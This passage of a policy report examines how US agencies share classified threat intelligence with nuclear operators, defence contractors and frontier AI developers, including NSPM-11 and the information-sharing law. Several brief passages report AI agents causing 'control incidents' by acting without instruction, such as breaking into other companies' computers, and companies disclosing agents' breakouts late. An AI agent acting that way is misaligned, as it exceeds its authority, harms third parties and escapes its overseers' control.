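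The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because she seems to have had in mind the department's nuclear weapons sites, where a successful attack could be far worse than sabotage at a power plant. But it partly holds, since GAO found that the department's list of weapons was longer even for sites where the danger was sabotage. The department's tougher standard also took longer to take effect, because those sites had until October 2006 to comply, two years longer than the NRC gave power plants.

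Some of Brian's claims also went further than the evidence. She said the commissioners had reduced the size of the vehicle bomb because the industry found it too expensive. According to GAO, the staff made the reduction, and they cited the record of past attacks.

Her more general objection, which does not depend on anyone's motives, was that the NRC had its reasoning backwards. She argued that it should first decide what the threat is and then who should meet it. If private guards cannot, she said, the government should take over and charge the industry. She expected an attack on a plant to be decided in three to eight minutes, while a police SWAT team would need at least an hour and a half to arrive and engage. If the NRC does not require guards to defend against a particular weapon, there may be nobody else who can arrive in time to do so.

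Public Citizen made a related argument in court, that the NRC had not explained the private-guard test and that the test let cost limit the public's protection. The judges upheld the rule in 2009, but they were deciding only whether the NRC had acted lawfully, not whether it had chosen the right attackers to defend against.

### Capture, correction or legal limit

A technical correction should rest on a fact that the staff missed or misjudged and that another analyst could confirm from the same material. The reduction in the size of the vehicle bomb partly meets this test, because anyone with the data can count how often terrorists have used large bombs. The shortage of land is also a fact, but it makes a large bomb harder to defend against without making one less likely.

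If the law limits what private guards can do, the commissioners can accept that an attack is plausible and still leave it out of the standard. They should then be able to name the law that limits the guards and the part of the government that will deal with the attack. Their decision on aircraft nearly meets this test. The NRC reasoned that shooting down an airliner takes military weapons, and it named the agencies responsible for air defence and airline security. Legal limits are a poor explanation for the removal of the two weapons. The commissioners' memorandum gave no legal reason for leaving them out, and a private company may build a wall or a screen. Legal limits can also change. In 2005 Congress gave the NRC the power to let guards use more sophisticated weapons, and the NRC should then have reconsidered attacks it had previously thought guards could not handle.

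If the industry had captured the NRC, the agency would have changed the standard after industry objections without any new facts, while rejecting comparable requests from states or campaigners. The staff's decision to drop some weapons comes closest to this pattern, because the industry had asked for it and the intelligence had not changed. But analysts can reread the same reports and honestly change their minds. The staff also resisted NEI on the violent insider and on one weapon. The industry probably influenced how far the standard rose, but the evidence is not enough to show that the NRC had stopped trying to protect the plants.

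Because the list of weapons the staff dropped is secret, the public cannot check how often terrorists have used them. The auditors had access to the secret drafts, but they could still report only an appearance of influence, because the staff had analysed the intelligence and listened to the industry during the same weeks. If the staff had completed and dated an assessment before any operator saw the draft, the auditors could have compared later versions with it. The NRC could also have recorded whether each later change was about the attackers, the defences or the law. Both records would have made an auditor's job much easier, and the NRC could have kept them secret.

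### The same test for AI developers

Suppose officials write a classified threat description for AI developers in which a foreign intelligence service has bribed an engineer with access to the machines that store a model's weights. The developers reply that cutting engineers off from those machines would slow their research by a third, and in the next draft the officials change the description so that the bribed engineer no longer has access.

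This would be a technical correction if the developers had shown that engineers do not have such access. A legal limit would be something like the rule that a company generally may not break into a foreign service's computers to stop an attack. No such limit applies here, because a company is free to restrict its own staff's access to its own machines. If the only new information was the defence's burden on research, officials would have changed their description of the attacker to reduce that burden. They might be right to accept a weaker defence, but they should say so and keep the description unchanged.

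Officials would find it hard to check the developers' claim that a security rule slows research by a third. At one nuclear plant, NRC inspectors asked for the distance between the vehicle barrier and several buildings, and the measurements showed that the barrier was too close to at least two of them. A rule's effect on research can't be measured that way. Judging it takes people who have run similar systems, and many of them work for the developers or may want to. Officials could ask a rival company for a second opinion, but there are only a few, and all of them would save money if the rule were weaker.

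The companies' interests may also differ from one another, as the nuclear operators' did not. A large developer that already has expensive security might welcome a demanding standard because smaller competitors could not afford it. A strict requirement that the intelligence does not support can therefore also be a sign of capture, and an auditor who looked only for places where the industry had weakened the draft would miss it.

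The NRC had its own threat analysts, who had been reviewing the danger to plants since 1979 and could write a draft before hearing from the industry. GAO could therefore identify the industry's influence on the nuclear standard by comparing the January and April versions. A government that lacks people who understand how a frontier model is trained and stored might have to ask developers to help write the first draft. The developers' preferences may then be in it from the start, and comparing it with later drafts would not reveal them.

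## Sharing classified threat data with defence contractors

The NRC gives nuclear plants a conclusion about the attacker and requires them to act on it. The U.S. Department of Defense instead gives the companies that build its weapons pieces of the intelligence itself, some of it classified, and lets them decide what to do with it. The companies' binding security duties come from separate, public rules.

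### The voluntary programme

The sharing scheme is called the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, after the Department of Defense's term for the organisations that design, make and maintain military equipment. It has existed since 2008, according to LexBlog's *Department of Defense (DoD) Final Rule for the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)* (2016), and the department first wrote a regulation for it in 2012. The current version, part 236 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is publicly available as eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015).

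The programme protects companies' unclassified networks, which hold "covered defense information". This is unclassified information that contractors must still protect, such as engineering drawings with a military use.

To join, a company signs a standard framework agreement with the government. It then receives threat information but does not have to use it or change its systems, and it acts on the information at its own risk and expense. Either side can leave at any time. The Department of Defense shows the agreement only to companies it has verified as eligible. In its latest revision of the rule, the department (2024) recorded that a commenter had asked for a public copy so that companies could tell beforehand whether they could meet the terms. In reply, it pointed to its factsheets.

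The department's Cyber Crime Center, DC3, runs the exchange. Much of what it sends out is indicators, details such as an internet address or a file that can reveal an attack. It also analyses malicious software, suggests defences and connects its analysts with the companies' analysts. Members can attend quarterly meetings.

Unless the government agrees otherwise, a member may use the threat information only on systems in the United States that hold covered defense information or support critical military operations. Only U.S. citizens inside the company who need the information may see it. A member cannot pass it to another company, even one whose staff have clearances, though the government can approve sharing with an outside security firm that works for the member. Members may not build the information into products they sell.

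### What companies report

Reporting is compulsory whether or not a company has joined the programme. In 2015 the Department of Defense revised the regulation to require contractors to report cyber incidents that affect covered defense information, the systems that hold it, or the contractor's ability to provide critical support to military operations. Contractors must report within 72 hours of discovery, send DC3 any malicious software they isolate, and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the department wants to examine them. Programme members can also report lesser incidents if they think a warning would help others.

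A company may hesitate to volunteer such reports because they show its weaknesses to its biggest customer and possibly to its competitors. DC3 therefore removes the company's identity before sharing the lessons with other members. The regulation also protects details that identify a company indirectly, such as the location of a factory. If a support firm helping the government with a report leaks it, the reporting company can sue that firm for damages.

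Companies get much less anonymity within the government. According to DC3, officials can read copies of mandatory reports on a classified network within two hours of receipt, and several offices get an email, including one that assesses damage to defence programmes. The department may pass identifying details to criminal or counterintelligence investigators, and to others "for national security purposes", which could cover a great deal. It also treats mandatory reports as government information, which it can use for any lawful government purpose. But the regulation says membership is not meant to help or hurt a company competing for contracts.

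### Opening the programme to uncleared companies

At first a company needed a facility clearance and the means to store classified material. The department has since dropped both conditions for basic membership:

| Rule | Who could join | Estimated number eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Cleared contractors able to safeguard classified information | 2,650 |
| 2015 | All cleared contractors | 8,500, rising to 12,000 by 2022 |
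| 2024 | Any contractor with a system that handles covered defense information | Up to 80,000 |

The old eligibility conditions kept out many companies that wanted help. Applications rose from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, and the share from ineligible companies rose from 10% to 45%. Many of these companies were small, and the department worried that attackers could reach important information through contractors that spend little on security.

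Wider eligibility may not lead most companies to join. In March 2024 the programme had about 1,000 members, roughly one in twelve of the cleared contractors already eligible. The Department of Defense forecast growth of about 800 members a year, which would bring membership to around 2,580 in the second year of the new rule and 8,000 in the ninth.

Member companies without a clearance get the unclassified reports and can use the programme's online platform. A company still needs a facility clearance at Secret level or above and approved storage for Secret material to receive classified threat information electronically. It also needs an account for handling government encryption and access to the department's secure communications.

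Uncleared companies mostly miss out on context. Suppose American intelligence discovers that a foreign service is attacking makers of missile parts through their payroll software, using a server at a particular address. An uncleared company might receive only the address and advice to block it. A cleared company might also learn about the payroll software, and could check its own copy for signs of an earlier attack. Blocking the address would help both companies until the attackers moved to a new server, but the cleared company would still know to monitor its payroll software.

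One commenter on the 2024 rule saw this problem and suggested that the department attach an "impact statement" to material for uncleared companies, explaining what the material meant and why they were receiving it. The department replied by describing its privacy and classification procedures, which did not really address the suggestion. Even a sentence such as "attackers are using payroll software" might be more useful to a small company than another hundred addresses, if officials could release it without revealing how they knew.

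### Filtering traffic with secret signatures

In 2011 the Pentagon tried using secret intelligence to protect defence contractors without showing it to them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend American networks, supplied signatures (patterns that identify malicious code). Internet providers checked the contractors' incoming traffic against these signatures and blocked whatever matched, so the government did not need to monitor the contractors' networks directly.

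AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink filtered traffic for 15 contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, according to Nextgov's *NSA partners with ISPs to prevent cyberattacks on defense companies* (2011). By August about 20 companies were taking part. About midway through the 90-day pilot, deputy defence secretary William Lynn said it had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions and revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen", according to Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the government had already decided to expand the pilot to the rest of the defence industry and to other critical infrastructure.

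Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon and were less impressed. According to a summary in *NewsBites*, a newsletter from the security training organisation SANS, they found that the pilot showed internet providers could be trusted with NSA data and especially helped companies with weaker security. But they also found that some of the signatures were out of date when the pilot began, and that the signatures often stopped only attacks the companies could have handled anyway.

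Lynn and the researchers could both be right. If a filter blocks a hundred intrusions, and the company's own software would have blocked 95 of them, the filter has prevented only five additional intrusions. Whether secret intelligence is worth sharing depends on that additional number, which is harder to measure. Someone has to compare each NSA signature with what the company already had, or let the traffic continue to the company's own defences in a safe test.

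A short pilot with 20 companies can't precisely measure the share of detections that came from data the company lacked. If evaluators examined 50 detections and found 3 that did, the observed share would be 6%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, assuming the detections were independent. They probably aren't independent, because one group of attackers may send the same malicious email to several contractors, so the range is wider. The companies had also volunteered, and some were among the country's largest contractors, which presumably knew more about their attackers than a small supplier would.

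The data could be valuable even at a low rate. Three extra detections could matter more than the other 47 if they involved a foreign service about to steal a weapons design. I think the evaluation is good evidence that the NSA was sending stale or familiar data in 2011, but weak evidence about how much fresh intelligence could help. The head of U.S. Cyber Command acknowledged early shortcomings in how the pilot shared data but said the government had learned from them, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD ...*. He also argued that the industry does not always see the attempted attacks on it.

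Accounts differ on what the government got in return. EPIC (2013), an American privacy group, sued for documents about the pilot and said they showed that the Pentagon had required companies to disclose information about traffic on private networks. This contradicted the Department of Homeland Security's assurances that participants would not be compelled to send information to federal agencies. EPIC's claim is compatible with the finding that the government did not need to monitor the networks itself, because a company can monitor them and report to the government. An agreement for AI developers would have to specify what information goes back to the government, especially if the traffic includes customers' conversations with a model.

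### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a joint version of the pilot in May 2012. In February 2013 President Obama ordered its expansion to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, banking and information technology. The program, renamed Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, gave approved commercial providers indicators classified as high as Top Secret, which they used to protect their customers. A company could also qualify to use the data on its own network if it met the same security requirements as a provider.

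A year later the expansion had barely started, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). In March 2014 the programme served organisations in only three sectors, including the defence industry. It had two working providers and had added none since DHS took over. By May it protected 40 organisations.

Security checks were one reason for the delay. DHS had signed agreements with 22 companies that wanted to become providers or use the data themselves, but most lacked the necessary security, and vetting a company could take eight months. DHS had also done little to explain the programme to the organisations it was meant to protect, and left most of that work to the providers.

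Data quality was again a problem. DHS sent out 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One of the only two working providers complained that some were redundant, that the format varied, and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS staff checked the indicators by hand and could not confirm that they were accurate or unique to the programme, so three years after the pilot the government still could not tell whether its secret data added anything.

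DHS accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it had already installed a system for managing classified indicators. It also defended keeping people in the process, arguing that they could stop an indicator from blocking lawful communications. Some human review is reasonable, because a provider that misapplies a secret filter could block innocent traffic, and its customers would have trouble finding out why.

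### NSA's own services for contractors

The NSA now works directly with contractors through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. One of the center's services grew out of a 2020 test of a protective lookup service. When someone clicks a link, their computer has to look up the numerical address behind the website's name, and the protective service blocks names it associates with attackers. The NSA hired a commercial company to run the service, and Anne Neuberger, then the agency's cybersecurity director, said it could cut malware attacks on a network by 92%, according to FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors* (2020). But the figure doesn't show how many of those attacks the contractors' other defences would have stopped.

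The center also lists the machines that a contractor has exposed to the internet, scans them for flaws, and ranks repairs by which flaws attackers are already exploiting. The ranking is a useful way to pass on intelligence because a contractor can fix the most urgent flaw first without knowing who is exploiting it or how the NSA found out. The NSA also shares non-public intelligence about threats to the defence industry, and the Pentagon pays for all these services.

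Companies qualify for NSA's cybersecurity services if they have an active defence contract or subcontract, or access to non-public defence information, according to the agency's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024). NSA signs non-disclosure agreements with them. A company with no security team can still use some of the services because commercial providers help set them up, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*.

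### The binding rules are public

The Pentagon sets minimum security requirements through its contracts rather than through this sharing. A standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to safeguard covered defense information and report incidents. The detailed requirements are in NIST 800-171, a public document from the government's standards institute, and include assessing risks and protecting communications. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors meet the security requirements for their contracts. The NSA says its services can help with several of the NIST requirements, but a contractor can comply without seeing a classified report.

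This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty with the nuclear standard. A contractor, a member of Congress or a journalist can read the requirements and argue that they are too weak or too expensive. Foreign spies can read them too, but they learn only the minimum a contractor should be doing, not which of the spies' servers the NSA has found.

Public rules work best for precautions that remain useful against many attackers, such as limiting who can open a file. A list of hostile servers would be out of date before officials could finish a public rulemaking, so it makes sense to send it privately and often. However, the government may know that an attack defeats the public requirements and still only be able to advise companies to do more, and companies can ignore the advice if they find it too expensive.

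### AI developers without a defence contract

A frontier AI developer with no defence work could not join the Pentagon's programme, because none of its systems would hold covered defense information. It would also usually be ineligible for the NSA's services. Whether the government should share intelligence with such companies is a separate policy question, but most of the existing arrangements would need little change to include them. A framework agreement, quick warnings and help from government analysts do not depend on the company doing defence work. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services already extended classified protection to companies outside the defence industry, including those in the information technology sector.

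Even a developer with a Pentagon contract might get less help than it expects. Under the current rule, it could use the government's indicators on the system that holds defence information, but it would need written permission to use them on a separate system where it trains its models, which is the system a thief would most want to enter. The restriction to U.S. citizens would also exclude some of the engineers who run the training system. A developer that sells AI for cyber defence probably could not train its product on the shared data.

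Filtering through a provider would suit developers better in some ways, because a cloud company with the right clearances could run the secret signatures for developers that rent its computers. But a developer's staff would know only that something had been blocked, and might not search the rest of their network for the same attacker. This kind of filter also wouldn't detect the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

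Anonymity would be much harder to preserve for AI developers than for defence contractors. A warning about an attack on "a defence contractor" could refer to any of thousands of companies. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a warning that thieves have copied part of a model from "an AI company" could identify the victim to every reader, especially if it describes the computer system. DC3 could remove more detail, but that would make the warning less useful. It might be better to ask developers to agree in advance which facts their competitors may learn.

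The contract rules would not carry over to AI developers. The Pentagon can insist on NIST 800-171 and CMMC because companies want its money, and a developer that doesn't want a defence contract can refuse. The government would need a law or other leverage to impose a comparable security baseline or the 72-hour reporting duty. If developers received intelligence but did not have to report attacks, officials could end up like DHS by 2014, sending out secret indicators without knowing whether any had detected an attack.

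## Threat intelligence for AI developers in United States policy

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump told several agencies to offer willing AI companies help similar to what defence contractors receive. He also told them to offer support that the contractor programme lacks, such as help with vetting staff. So far there is little public evidence that the agencies have done so.

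NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, Biden's priorities included security, safety and hiring. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" after less than 20 months, so any arrangement with developers based only on Biden's memorandum lost its basis. A later president could rescind NSPM-11 without the approval of Congress.

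### The offer to "willing" companies

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gives the job to the Secretary of War (who runs the Pentagon), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who is to work through that agency's AI Security Center. They must consult the president's science adviser. None of the four is in overall charge, and agencies have to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so all four could in principle contact a developer separately.

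Their task is to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's most advanced AI. One danger that Trump named is malicious distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The rival acquires some of the original's abilities without ever touching the weights. The partnerships may include:

- threat intelligence;
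- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting personnel;
- joint research on security problems that companies could not tackle alone;
- better physical and computer security at data centres;
- technical support like that for defence contractors.

Some of these would let a company benefit from intelligence it never reads. In a joint exercise, NSA testers could break in using a method they had seen a foreign service use, and the company could fix the vulnerability without learning who else knew about it. Vetting could work similarly. A developer can check an applicant's references but cannot find out that his last employer was a front for a foreign intelligence service. An official could advise the company to investigate him further without explaining why, though an innocent applicant would then have no chance to answer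 the suspicion.

The word "may" lets the agencies offer as much or as little of this as they like. NSPM-11 creates no right that a company could enforce in court, and the work depends on funding from Congress. The word "willing" means that developers can decline. The developer with the weakest security might do so because it does not want officials in its data centres, and nothing in the clause allows the government to insist.

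Trump ordered a security baseline in the same memorandum, but for the "national security enterprise" (the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work). A developer that sells to these agencies may have to follow some of the baseline's practices under its contracts, but the baseline could easily exclude the computers on which it trains its next public model. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex by early September, which might expand the offer to companies or be unrelated to it.

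Agencies can share only the intelligence they have collected. In the public text, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI, including foreign models, uses and policies that threaten the United States. That would reveal what other countries are building, but a developer's security chief needs to know which foreign services are trying to steal from the company and how. The public text sets no comparable priority for collecting that intelligence. The agencies presumably collect it anyway through ordinary counterintelligence work, but they could still know more about Chinese models than about Chinese efforts to steal from AI developers.

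A dispute with the government could further complicate threat intelligence sharing. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in NSPM-11. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system the armed forces rely on. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year for certain reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. An agency could therefore keep sharing intelligence with a company it had otherwise stopped working with, but it would have to report the exception to the White House within 30 days, which might discourage officials from using one.

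### After the deadline

The four officials' 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026, and they do not appear to have announced any partnership under the clause by then. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a company that receives classified warnings has good reasons not to disclose it.

At the time, the NSA planned to start moving to five new mission centres in October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*. One will focus on AI, and the agency expects the new structure to reach full capacity in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*. The CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for industry, and it has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. But that office exists to get companies' help with the CIA's missions,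 not to protect the companies.

The clearest product so far is public guidance from the NSA's AI centre, the standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Published in October, it lists ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, such as breaking into another company's computers. NSA (2026) encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices.

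A control incident is a different problem from espionage. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in an ordinary cyber incident someone attacks the system, whereas in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. The agencies count an agent that an attacker has tricked as following instructions, so a foreign intelligence service that hijacked a developer's agent would not by itself have caused a control incident. Some of the advice, such as limiting each agent's access to what it needs, would still hinder a thief, but a developer would not learn from the ten practices who the thieves are.

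### Who would brief a developer

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign intelligence service plans to enter a developer's training computers through a small maintenance contractor. Several bodies might warn the developer, but none has a clear public duty to do so.

The NSA's AI Security Center, part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, is the obvious candidate to share threat intelligence with AI developers. It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, because Trump has taken to calling AI "super intelligence" and agencies have changed their names to match. On its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA promises "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry to defend the nation's AI. But the mission at the top of the page is to promote secure AI within national security systems and the defence industry, which does not cover developers with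 no defence work.

The FBI investigates computer intrusions and would probably contact a developer if it suspected an employee, as it did at OpenAI, or after a break-in. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the FBI director, among others, but gave him no named role in the partnerships. This omission is strange because much of the danger comes from insiders.

CISA coordinates security advice for critical infrastructure and runs a joint cyber defence initiative with leading AI companies. It may not have the staff to do much more. It had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director by June 2026, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government.

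NIST's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), knows the developers well because it has voluntary agreements to test their models. But it is part of a standards agency and would have to get any intelligence about spies from elsewhere. Horizon also noted that NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department.

Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and the public. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton heads it and, as Director of National Intelligence, is also one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships. Holding both roles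 makes him the best placed to decide which agency should make the call.

Clayton's colleagues on the Force may make companies more careful about what they tell it. One is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Within days of the companies' accord with the White House, the FTC laid the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over product safety. A developer might welcome a warning from Clayton but hesitate to describe its weaknesses to a group that includes Ferguson.

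### Briefings that go the other way

Much of what officials call sharing is companies briefing the government. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to leading developers because it wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Under the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409, developers can give officials early access to certain models for up to 30 days. The NSA learns from this what a model can do, but the developer may learn nothing about who wants to steal it.

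A case from December shows how quickly information can move from developers to the government. Frontier AI developers had found possible weaknesses in the mathematics that protects encrypted data and told the government. The NSA then urged agencies that work with national security systems to upgrade, although it and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* noted that thieves might steal such discoveries from the companies. A developer that shares these discoveries therefore also becomes a more attractive target for theft, which seems a good reason for the government to send it better warnings in return.

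The Treasury's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, also treats developers mostly as suppliers of information. The White House announced in July that it would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information on software flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A developer's model might find a flaw in a program that banks use, and the banks could then fix it. The developer also benefits if it runs the same program, but information about software flaws would not reveal that a foreign intelligence service was paying its engineers.

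The Super Intelligence Force has also focused on getting information from companies. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force began work in mid-October by telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Officials had some reason to be impatient. Several companies had disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

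By 12 November, the Force's officials were urging agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, and possibly for longer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. They reasoned that fear of punishment may stop companies from sharing important information. Emil Michael, the Force's vice chair and the Pentagon's technology chief, described progress on national standards for reporting incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Public accounts of the meeting include no plan for what information developers would receive in return.

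Events in June showed the harm of having no regular channel. On 12 June, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the trigger was only a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's restrictions. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blamed a "pickup game" in which the two sides improvised the rules because they had no shared set of facts. A channel would not have guaranteed agreement, but if officials had intelligence about someone preparing to use the jailbreak, Anthropic could hardly have judged the order fairly without hearing some of it.

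### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed this Act to help companies and government bodies share information about cyber threats. It does not let uncleared employees read classified reports. Much of its practical value comes from what it lets companies safely do and say in response.

If a cleared engineer learns which hostile server to look for and finds it in her company's records, the company may want to search its network further, warn a competitor and tell the government. The Act protects the company from liability for monitoring its own systems and exempts the exchange with the competitor from antitrust law, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The company also keeps its trade secret protection, and journalists cannot get its report to the government through freedom of information laws. Federal agencies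 may use what they receive only for cybersecurity purposes. The antitrust exemption probably matters more to AI developers than to most companies, because they have only a handful of direct competitors, and private meetings among them to discuss their operations would otherwise raise antitrust concerns.

The Act's protection covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". These terms describe hostile servers and malicious software well, but they describe some of the espionage that worries AI developers poorly. A company would be much less confident that the Act covered a warning to its rivals about a job applicant with a suspicious history or a recorder behind a television.

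The Act has also become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The Act expired during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| Early 2026 | It lapsed again briefly, and Congress then extended it to 30 September |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it to 11 December |

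As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. The House of Representatives has passed an annual defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and require the government to be able to share threat indicators in real time, subject to the protection of classified information. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

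If the Act lapsed, a developer's cleared staff would keep their clearances, so an agency could presumably still brief them, but the company's lawyers might advise it to say little in reply. A lapse would also harm the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, because industry associations say the administration has made clear that it depends on the Act's protections.

### Three ways to organise the sharing

Proposals for a more permanent arrangement differ mainly in who would see all the threat information. Hersman wants an AI threat fusion centre, and cites the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that proposes a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". A more modest option is a single federal contact point that would take companies' calls and direct them to the right agency. Companies could also set up an information sharing and analysis centre, which firms in other industries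 already use to exchange warnings.

Take an invented case with three clues. The NSA has intercepted messages in which a foreign service discusses firms that maintain cooling equipment at data centres. One developer has caught a cooling technician photographing its servers, and another has found an unknown device on the network that controls its cooling. In their simplest forms, the three designs would treat the clues like this:

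| Design | Who would see the NSA's intercept | Who would see both developers' reports | What the developers would probably learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion centre | Its cleared analysts | The same analysts | That the clues may belong to one operation, if officials can release that |
| Single contact point | Only the NSA, unless it decides to share | Staff of the contact office | Which agency to talk to, and whatever that agency tells them |
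| Information-sharing centre | Nobody, unless the NSA briefs cleared members | The member companies | That another company has had trouble with its cooling systems |

The information-sharing centre would probably be the fastest of the three, because two uncleared engineers could share what they had seen the same afternoon. It would also be the worst at hiding which company had reported what. The contact point would cost little, and a developer would not have to choose among the NSA, the FBI and CISA during a break-in. But its staff might refer the technician to the FBI and the device to CISA without anyone noticing the connection.

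A fusion centre has the best chance of spotting an operation by a capable foreign service, which may leave only one faint clue at each company. But it would also hold the government's intelligence and details of every company's weaknesses in one place, so a single spy inside it could do enormous damage. Hersman is more concerned with misuse than with theft, especially the use of a model to help make a biological weapon. Analysts working on misuse would need to know which abilities malicious groups are looking for, whereas catching the cooling technician takes people who understand foreign espionage and data centres. One centre could employ both kinds of analyst, but a government that built it only to address misuse might well leave out the experts on espionage and data centres.

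## Running a cleared security programme inside an AI company

Whichever agency briefs AI developers can give classified details only to people who may lawfully receive them. Most companies get that permission through the National Industrial Security Program, which governs how private firms handle U.S. government secrets. Its rules are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The rules suit a defence contractor with American owners and staff, but they are harder to follow for a frontier AI developer that has foreign investors, employs researchers from many countries or regularly publishes its work.

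### Joining the programme

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it, and the government must have a legitimate need for it to see classified information. That need can come from a sale, but the rules also cover agreements such as joint research with a federal laboratory, in which the laboratory contributes staff or equipment but no money. An agency could therefore probably sponsor a developer through one of the security partnerships in NSPM-11. *Harden It or Ship It*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, suggests that these partnerships may bring companies new obligations as well as closer cooperation.

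The company must appoint a senior management official, who is accountable for running the facility, and a facility security officer, who supervises the protection of classified information. It also needs someone, who can be the security officer, to run an insider-threat programme, which collects signs that an employee may be leaking or stealing secrets. All must hold clearances at the facility's level and, except in rare cases, be U.S. citizens. The senior management official must consider classified threat reports when making decisions, so at least one person with power over the budget will have read them.

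A cleared company must also promptly tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations. A developer that found a recorder behind a television, for example, would have to report it even if nobody had ever discussed classified work in that room. The company must report other matters to the agency that oversees its clearance, usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). These include changes of ownership, suspicious approaches to cleared employees, and information that casts doubt on an employee's reliability, though the company must not pass on mere rumour.

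DCSA inspects cleared companies as often as it thinks necessary, sometimes without notice, and may examine any area under the company's control. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year. These inspections are meant to protect classified information, which does not normally include a model's weights, so a developer could pass every inspection while keeping its weights on a badly protected server.

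### Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence

A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified documents. Intelligence that could reveal how an agency collects it, such as an intercepted message, is often classed as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs the responsible agency's permission to read SCI, and normally has to read it in an accredited room, known as a SCIF, that meets the standards of Intelligence Community Directive 705. These rooms keep sound and electronic signals from escaping, and people leave their phones outside.

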